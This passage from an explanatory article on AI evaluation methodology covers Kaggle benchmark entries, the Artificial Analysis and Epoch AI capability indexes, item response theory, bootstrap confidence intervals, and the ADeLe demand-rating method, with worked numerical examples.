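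A test that an AI system wrote could still be good. The complaint matters more because judges who miss careless writing may also miss a wrong answer key. While the competition was running, two Kaggle employees, Kang and Aaron (2026), explained in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that judging creativity still takes human experts, and that getting the experts to agree is work in itself.

Some entrants published measured scores. Lothian's *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes a planning test in which models draw up staff rosters with 105 to 3,360 slots. Software calculates the best possible roster and scores the model's attempt against it, from 0 to 100. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small rosters to 28.6 on large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall with 63.1, behind GPT-5.4 with 71.4, but on large rosters it led GPT-5.4 by 47.6 to 31.2.

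The best possible roster is a more stable reference point than a sample of people, but it doesn't show how well people would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 53.8 on large rosters may be far better than anyone could manage by hand. Lothian reports no human scores, so the results can't yet be converted to percentiles.

### Turn Bench

Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. zxsimon, one of its two creators, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that they had also entered a test of metacognition. A model's stated confidence may have no influence on what it does, so zxsimon considered inferring its confidence from bets instead. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $4 and passing costs nothing, a player who wants the highest average winnings should answer only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The inference works only if the model isn't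 avoiding risk for its own sake.

zxsimon moved from the idea of betting to games more generally. In zxsimon's view, a good test game has simple rules and one clear winning strategy, so a player who loses has probably failed at the ability being tested.

In the Farm Games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm that later produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that gathering yields 2 gold a day, and that a farm takes six days to build and then yields 6 gold a day. A player who needs 30 gold in ten days should build the farm, because four days of farming and gathering together yield 32 gold, while ten days of gathering yield only 20. After three days, the goal changes to 6 gold by the end of day six. The player now has to abandon the half-built farm and gather, because the three remaining days of gathering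 yield exactly 6 gold and the farm would be finished too late to produce any.

Some models failed at basic reasoning at the start and chose a plan that could not win. Others noticed the new goal but did not change their plan. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake" and then wrote, "I must finish what I started". Only the second kind of failure is clearly about executive functions, and a developer would have to read the game records to tell the two apart.

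The Battle Games are simplified Pokémon fights. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to discover which creatures are effective against which. In some versions the pattern reverses during the game. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, but then went back to its other creatures to confirm they were worse. It settled on a plan around turn 13, just as the pattern reversed, and did not look for a new plan. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory as well as inflexibility.

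A full evaluation covers eight versions of the games with 100 scenarios each, and a single game can last more than 20 turns. To save money, the software stops a game once the model has no way to win. It also awards a win in the Farm Games as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, because models that did so almost always went on to win. A model that later switched back would still be credited with a win.

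The two creators tried the Battle Games on five people, who all found them easy. This suggests that not everyone shares the models' difficulties, but it is far from the baseline that Burnell and colleagues describe. If only 55% of adults found the games easy, five adults chosen at random would all find them easy about one time in 20. Five people are also too few for a useful percentile, since each person shifts the result by 20 percentile points.

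zxsimon doubts that the scores carry over to real work. A good test, in zxsimon's view, should either closely resemble the work or give stable results when the prompts and context change, and Turn Bench does neither. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to their success at work, but little comparable evidence exists for language models.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their framework. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they call for studies to confirm these links. One such study could check whether the models that kept building doomed farms also persist with failing plans in software projects.

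## Merging many benchmarks into one number: the Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes

Google DeepMind's framework keeps its ten faculties separate, but many people choosing between models want a single ranking. Artificial Analysis produces one by giving every model the same nine tests and averaging the results. Epoch AI produces another from about 40 benchmarks, although a typical model has taken only a fraction of them. Epoch simultaneously estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

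### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The index has four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the details:

| Area | Test | Items | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (projects that produce files) | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows in business software) | 657 | 5% | Yes |
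| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
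| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Private tests make up 60% of the index, and this is the first version in which they are the majority.

The weights don't show how much each item counts. CritPt's 40 problems and HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions each make up 10% of the index, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 of HLE-Diamond's expert questions. Ten of AA-Omniscience's 15 points depend on how many questions a model answers correctly. The other five depend on how rarely it guesses when it doesn't know, so a model that declined every question would get all five.

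Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in the Intelligence Index on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62 points, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

At the October launch, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Astra was about seven points ahead on the science tests. If science had made up half of the index and the other areas a sixth each, Astra would have led by one or two points. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but only 46 points overall.

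A weighted average also requires a score for every model on every test. A firm that runs all the tests itself can get these scores for current models. But models from 2023 would score close to zero on most of the tests, so their averages would barely distinguish them. Each new version of the index starts a new scale. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time.

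### Item response theory

Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different tests. In its simplest form, described in Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the chance of a correct answer depends on one number for the person's ability and one for the question's difficulty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as if it were one question that a model can get partly right. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

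expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, the number Epoch AI publishes, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. If C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score is higher if C is greater than D and lower if C is less than D.

The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. They are WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles from which the ARC-AGI-3 games descend:

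| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, as long as their capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a much wider range.

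### How models with no test in common can be compared

Take three models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not taken | 50% |

A's capability equals the difficulty of test 1, because it scored 50%. By the formula, a score of 88% puts B 20 points above test 1, and 12% puts it 20 points below test 2, so test 2 is 40 points harder than test 1. C's capability equals the difficulty of test 2, so C is 40 points above A, although the two models have never answered the same question.

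The comparison depends entirely on B. If B's training data had included some of test 1's answers and B had scored 95% instead of 88%, the same calculation would put B 29 points above test 1. The gap between A and C would grow from 40 points to 49, though neither had changed. In the real index, many models link each pair of tests, which reduces the effect of any one model, but contamination that affects most of the linking models would still distort the scale.

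In Epoch AI's 2025 data on three mathematics tests, Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 had no test in common. Llama 2-70B had a score only on GSM8K (70%), while GPT-5 had scores only on a mock version of an American school competition and on the much harder FrontierMath. The index can still compare them because models such as GPT-4 had scores on both GSM8K (92%) and the mock competition (1%). It put Llama 2-70B at 117 and GPT-5 at 150.

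*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The index now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing and similar effects. Scores close to 0% or 100% give little information, because models with very different capabilities can get them. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

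The data alone do not determine the numbers on the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling the distances between them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model gives the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

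These were the top scores in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The order of these four is uncertain, since each interval is about six points wide and only 1.4 points separate first from fourth. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

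### Rating each test case: AGI-Elo

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates individual test cases instead of whole benchmarks. It borrows the Elo system from chess and treats each attempt as a match between a model and a test case, which the model wins by solving it. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten matches out of eleven. A surprising result changes both ratings more than an expected one.

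The Elo curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but every case has the same slope. Because each case has its own rating, an evaluator can see how many cases lie far above a model's level. For example, two driving systems might both handle 95% of situations, but one might fail on situations just beyond its ability and the other on much harder ones. Sun and colleagues tried the method on vision, language and action tasks, and used the distance between a model and the hardest cases to estimate how far it is from mastering a task.

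### The bootstrap, step by step

Any of these scores would have been different with different test items. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary, using only the results the evaluator already has.

If a system solves 70 of 100 items, the evaluator can picture the results as 100 cards, 70 marked "right" and 30 marked "wrong". The method has four steps:

1. Draw a card at random, write down the result and put the card back.
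2. Do this 100 times, which gives a new test of the same length. Some cards come up several times, and about 37 never come up.
3. Work out the percentage of right answers on the new test. It might be 67.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times, sort the 10,000 percentages, and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining scores run from about 61 to 79, which is the 95% interval. With 400 items and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 65.5 to 74.5, because quadrupling the number of items halves its width.

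The interval for a plain percentage can also be calculated with a formula. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 70 gives the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for scores without a simple formula, such as a median or a capability estimate from Epoch AI's model. Neither method corrects for wrong answer keys or contamination, which would affect the redrawn tests as much as the original.

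Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) brought the bootstrap into wider use in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Researchers often trained an agent only a few times on each Atari game and published an average without a margin of error. The paper recommends resampling the training runs separately within each game. This measures how much luck in training affects the score, but not how much the choice of games does, because the games stay fixed.

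A published error bar may also cover less than readers assume. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and plots one standard error on either side of the mean. That interval contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions were chosen for the test.

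### Redrawing related items together

The card method assumes that each item adds independent information. But the 100 items might be 20 stories with five questions each, and a system that misunderstands a story may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, a system that scores 70% answers every question correctly on 14 stories and none on the other six, so the test has only 20 independent results. Redrawing whole stories instead of single items gives an interval from 50% to 90%, about twice as wide as before.

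Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on some popular tests, adjusting for groups of related questions more than triples the standard error. Generated variants need the same adjustment. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 items come from only 100 templates, so an evaluator estimating the error should resample templates rather than individual items.

### Comparing two systems item by item

Miller also recommends comparing two systems on each question instead of comparing their totals. Here are two systems on the same 100 items:

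| | Y solves it | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X solves it | 68 | 12 |
| X fails | 2 | 18 |

X scores 80 and Y scores 70. Their 95% intervals, 72 to 88 and 61 to 79, overlap. If the scores had come from different items, the 95% interval for X's lead would be −2 to 22, so the lead could be due to chance.

But both systems took the same items, and a redraw with many hard items would lower both scores together. When the evaluator draws an item and records both systems' results for it, most of the shared variation cancels out. The interval for X's lead is now about 3 to 17, which excludes zero. This method requires no new testing, but it does require the results for every item, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

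One model may be ahead of another in nearly every redraw even though their intervals in Epoch AI's table overlap. Both capability estimates depend on the same estimated benchmark difficulties, so their errors can rise and fall together.

### Very small tests

If a system solves all 20 items on a test, every redraw also gives 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The standard formula gives a zero-width interval too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises the formula because its intervals are too narrow on small tests, and recommends other methods, including a simple Bayesian one. This method starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, and for the perfect score it gives an interval from about 84% to almost 100%.

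Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) go further in *HiBayES*, which analyses related tests together so that the results of each inform the estimates for the others. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. Agent tests are often small because each task is expensive to run.

Six of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index have fewer than 150 items. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a score with a standard error of up to 6 points. The test makes up 15% of the index, so it alone could add a standard error of 0.9 points to the total. A one-point lead, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's over Opus 5.5, is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

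### Redrawing whole benchmarks

Redrawing items shows how a score might change with other questions of the same kind, while redrawing whole benchmarks shows how it might change if the evaluators had chosen other tests. In its October results, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 45% on CritPt, 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, for a simple average of about 46%. Redrawing the items within each test gives this average a standard error of about 3 points, but redrawing the four tests gives about 6.

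The second figure is larger because the system's scores vary widely across the four tests. A system that scored 46% on all four would have no error of this kind. Publishing only the error from items would therefore make the average of a system with uneven scores look more certain than it is.

Epoch AI uses this approach for separate indexes of mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the software redraws each model's benchmark results within the subject and re-estimates its capability. For mathematics and coding, it typically does this 10,000 times, and also varies the difficulties and slopes within their margins of error. The result still depends on the pool of benchmarks, because redrawing cannot add a kind of coding work that no benchmark tests.

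### One underlying ability, or two, or three

A single index makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Researchers have used factor analysis and related methods to check this, and have reached different answers:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić (2023), *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* | 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another | One factor, with 85% of the variance |
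| Burnham (2025), *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Essentially the same data source as the Epoch index | Two components |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 models on 27 tasks | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling |

Burnham's first component is close to the Epoch index. Ho and colleagues describe the second, "Claudiness", as strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

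The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Ilić's larger leaderboard had only a handful of tests, too few to reveal several separate abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues used 27 tasks, including some that measured basic text prediction.

The share of variance that one component explains also depends on the range of models. Imagine ten tests on which each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that test, and each specific skill has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. If the models range from tiny to very large, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one component would account for 95% of the variance. Among leading models only, general ability might have a standard deviation of just 5 points, and the same component would account for 55% on the same tests. Buyers usually choose among leading models, where specific skills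 account for more of the variation in scores.

Even a very large first factor would not show that models have one general ability. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A company that spends more on training may improve many unrelated skills at once, which would make scores rise together across models. Burnham's second component may likewise reflect one company's priorities, in which case it could disappear if those priorities changed.

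### Whether one number is enough

A single number works fairly well for tracking progress over several years. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that agents can complete. On models held out of the fit, the estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

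A single overall score is much less useful for choosing a model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall when it led the Epoch index. It scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for coding, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for coding despite a lower overall score of 164.

The index can also rank specialised models low. In the 2025 data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small programming model, and Llama 2-13B both solved about a third of GSM8K, but the Qwen model scored 85 overall and the Llama model scored 105.

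Epoch AI scales all its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the main index. Readers can therefore use them to tell whether a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at coding.

### Scales that move

If an item response model fitted its data perfectly, a test-taker's estimated ability would not depend on which items it took, apart from sampling error. The manual for the statistics program Stata calls this invariance. Epoch AI's index has this property only approximately. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly as new models and benchmarks are added, even for models with no new results.

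Some shifts have been larger. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, rose from 134.9 in the 2025 data to 140.6 in September 2026. The earlier score is below the later 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4. The difference equals about five months of progress at the frontier, though new results for Kimi K2 itself may account for part of it. GPT-6 Astra also rose, from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

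Ho and colleagues note that if Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method would count it almost twice, even though the questions and answers were the same. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks publish only averages.

They also acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, contain errors, and may use different harnesses from those in real products. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate the lead of closed models.

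Results from Artificial Analysis are consistent with that suspicion. Between version 4.3 of its index and the mostly private version 5, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. But version 5 also has different and harder tests, so private items may explain only part of the change. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest reasoning effort also grew, from 20 points to 29.

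In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's scale is as large as one from 100 to 110. The forum post *General capability* objects that this equality comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, much as it does with IQ. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. With a different curve, the models could stay in the same order while some gaps between them grew and others shrank. Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims that progress has sped up, although Ho and colleagues' comparison with time horizons gives the latter some outside support.

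Artificial Analysis has to revise its tests as models improve, and Epoch AI has to refit its scale as new results come in. Evaluators can avoid some of these changes by fixing the levels of a scale in advance according to what tasks demand, as the ADeLe method does.

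## Predicting success from the demands of a task: ADeLe

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, assesses difficulty from a benchmark's questions, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of the models that have taken the benchmark. A language model rates how much reasoning, knowledge, attention and so on each question requires. Evaluators combine these ratings with a system's results to estimate its abilities and predict which new questions it will get right.

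Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues described the method in a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026 as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Its last author, José Hernández-Orallo, had earlier proposed universal tests for machines and animals.

### Eighteen scales

The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists 18 kinds of demand:

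| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
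| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or websites. It is on the list because a system may have memorised a common question. Volume reflects the time a competent person would need. Ten additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they don't require more mathematical ability. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75%.

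Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). A written rubric describes every level and gives three example questions. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues expect about one person in 10^(l−1) to solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They apply this rule to every scale so that level 4 in logic should be as demanding as level 4 in law.

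The rule comes from education statistics and judgement, not from testing people on the items, and it doesn't always fit. In one question, a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long is enlarged to a width of 10 cm, and the solver has to find the new length (15 cm). Human raters and the model both put its main demand, knowledge of formal sciences, at level 2. By the rule, only about one person in ten could solve it, which is no better than guessing among its ten options. The levels are probably more reliable for ranking items than for estimating how many people could solve them.

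### Rating and filtering the items

GPT-4o rated each of the 16,108 items on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the scale's rubric and the item, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

Here are some of its ratings for three items:

| Scale | Question about a population | Question about Baron Todd | Question about a 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
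| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Natural-science knowledge | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Applied-science knowledge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Highest of all 18 scales** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

All three items are at level 2 for identifying relevant information. But if a system fails the third, it is probably because it lacks the specialist knowledge, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can pick out relevant facts. ADeLe therefore uses an item to measure an ability only if the item has no higher level on any other scale. Of these three, only the population question counts towards identifying relevant information. The third item counts towards applied-science knowledge, at level 5.

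The filter is a compromise, because almost no items make just one demand and a stricter rule would discard nearly everything. But it keeps items whose highest demands are tied, so an item at level 4 for both logic and law counts towards both. At level 5 it removes nothing, because no scale goes higher. A system's results on the hardest logic items may therefore partly reflect its knowledge of law or chemistry.

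### Reading off an ability

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot the share of items a system solves at each level and fit the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with the demand level in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Take an invented system with these results in logical reasoning:

| Demand level | Items | Solved |
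|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | 100 | 63 |
| 4 | 100 | 37 |
| 5 | 100 | 16 |

The success rate passes 50% midway between levels 3 and 4, so the system's ability is 3.5. It solves half of the 400 items. If a tester added 400 more items at level 5 and the system again solved 16% of them, its average would fall to 33%, but its ability would still be 3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the natural-science items that passed the filter and had an ability of 4.3. They point out that adding many copies of the hardest items would push its average below 40% without changing its ability.

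A system with an ability of 4.3 will still fail many level-4 items, so the score doesn't mean it can be trusted with them. A firm that needs 95% reliability would have to look further left on the curve, at much easier items.

The published abilities come from the area under the curve, which is almost the same as the 50% point when the curve is steep. For the invented system, the area is 3.52. The two can differ when the curve is flat, so a slope of 0.3 and a 50% point of 4 give an area of about 4.9.

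Very capable systems cause a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to the fit at level 20, where they assume every system fails, and give it half of the total weight. This hardly affects a system that already fails most level-5 items. But if a system solves 90% of items at every level, the assumption largely determines where its curve falls to 50%. Some of the published abilities are above 5, where the battery has no separate levels to check them against.

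Zhou and colleagues estimated profiles for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had more knowledge, though the gain from the second-largest to the largest model in a family was small. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. They also did better at modelling other people's minds, but only about 300 items tested this.

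### Agreement with human raters

Five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. If the ratings for an item were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating. They measured agreement with the r_WG index, which is 1 when raters always choose the same level and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random choices. By convention, a value above 0.7 is good.

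Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the discussions. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied-science knowledge to 0.94 for natural-science knowledge and verbal expression.

The agreement is weaker than these figures suggest. By the index's usual formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item would score about 0.83. GPT-4o may therefore often be off by one level, which matters on a scale with only six. The human raters had also helped develop the method, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

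Zhou and colleagues found several items that GPT-4o rated much higher than the humans did, but none that it rated two or more levels lower. For example, the humans rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it at level 4. The humans may have regarded the question as pure biology, which belongs on the natural-science scale.

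### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, but not the text of the question, to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly.

The predictions were measured by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% and a 60% chance of success to two items that a model solves, and 70% and 30% to two that it fails. The predictor ranks three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

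The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For familiar tasks, the predictor had trained on other items from the same tasks. For the harder tests, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from its training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
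| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| An average of numerical codes for the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One rating of overall difficulty by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Unguessability and the five most informative scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

The fine-tuned Llama model predicts as well as the random forest on familiar tasks, but it takes about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest takes four seconds on a laptop chip. On unfamiliar material, predictions based on the demand ratings are better, probably because "level 4 in logic" means much the same in a law exam as in a puzzle, while a predictor that relies on wording may learn clues that work in only one benchmark.

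Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, presents the method in its summary, *ADeLe*, as a way to predict performance on new tasks. The unseen benchmarks are the best test of that. The "unseen tasks" are an easier test, because 14 of the 63 tasks are subjects within one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so a predictor could train on its chemistry questions and then be tested on its biology questions.

On unseen benchmarks, the 18 scales improve prediction by only about 0.05 over a single GPT-4o rating of each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. That single rating does slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama model. Most of the scales add little once the five best are in use. A full profile may still help a developer understand why a model fails, but these results weaken the case that all 18 scales are necessary for prediction.

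The advantage also nearly disappears for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. On unseen benchmarks, predictions from the demand ratings score 0.710 for o1, and those from the fine-tuned Llama model score 0.704, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few items hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the o1 result is probably a better guide than the GPT-4o result to how this version would work on them.

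The advantage of the demand ratings is clearer in the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. If a predictor gives many items an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them should succeed. With the demand ratings, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama model. A firm that sends questions to a person whenever the model's predicted chance of success falls below 80% would depend on this kind of accuracy.

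All these results come from a cleaned set of questions. The researchers started with 21,996 items and removed 27% of them, mainly because GPT-4o judged them ambiguous, subjective or marked with the wrong answer, or because two models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Real users also ask ambiguous questions, which are not filtered out in advance.

### Combining abilities and demands by formula

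Evaluators can also predict success without training a predictor. They subtract each demand from the matching ability, turn each difference into a probability with the S-shaped curve, and average the probabilities. For example, a system might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give probabilities of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their arithmetic mean is 67%, but their geometric mean is only 52% because the system falls well short of one demand.

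Fourati's rescoring of the AGI battery used the same family of averages but had no results to test which exponent was right. Here, each exponent can be tested by how well it predicts success. Averaged across the 15 models, the AUROC was 0.741 for the arithmetic mean (exponent 1), 0.738 for the geometric mean (exponent 0) and 0.757 for an exponent of 0.25. This suggests that strengths partly make up for weaknesses, at least on these questions. The differences are small, though, and all three averages predict less well than the random forest does on familiar tasks.

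### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers can also use demand ratings to check a benchmark's construct validity before testing any system on it. Zhou and colleagues check whether the benchmark is sensitive, meaning that its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and specific, meaning that the items place little demand on other abilities.

In a 2026 post, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team scored 14 benchmarks for validity. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. Omni-Math scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and LiveBench's mathematics section 17% each. The other nine, including questions from the SAT and LSAT (the American admissions tests for college and law school), scored 0%.

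The percentages appear to be the number of scales that a benchmark both claims and measures, divided by the number that it claims or measures. SciBench's 40% would then be two scales out of five. By this formula, a test that measured its one claimed ability perfectly but also made three other demands would score only 25%.

A benchmark can score 0% even if its questions require the ability in its description. TimeQA and TempReason, for instance, are meant to test reasoning about time, but according to the preprint their items cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Such a test can show that a system has reached a certain level but not how far beyond it the system can go. Specificity also isn't always desirable. MedCalcBench, another of the nine, asks for medical calculations, for which a doctor needs both medical knowledge and arithmetic. The scores are therefore a stronger criticism of tests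 meant to isolate an ability than of tests that imitate a job.

The ratings are more persuasive when they explain conflicting results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scores close to 100% on GSM8K, but 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. People have cited results like these as evidence both that models can reason and that they cannot. GSM8K's items are near the bottom of the reasoning scales, while OlymMATH's are mostly at levels 3 and 4, with more at level 4 in the hard half. A model with middling reasoning ability could produce all three scores.

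A harder test does not necessarily demand more reasoning. Companies often cite GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of expert science questions, as a test of reasoning. According to ADeLe's ratings, its questions require more specialist knowledge than the rest of the set but slightly less reasoning.

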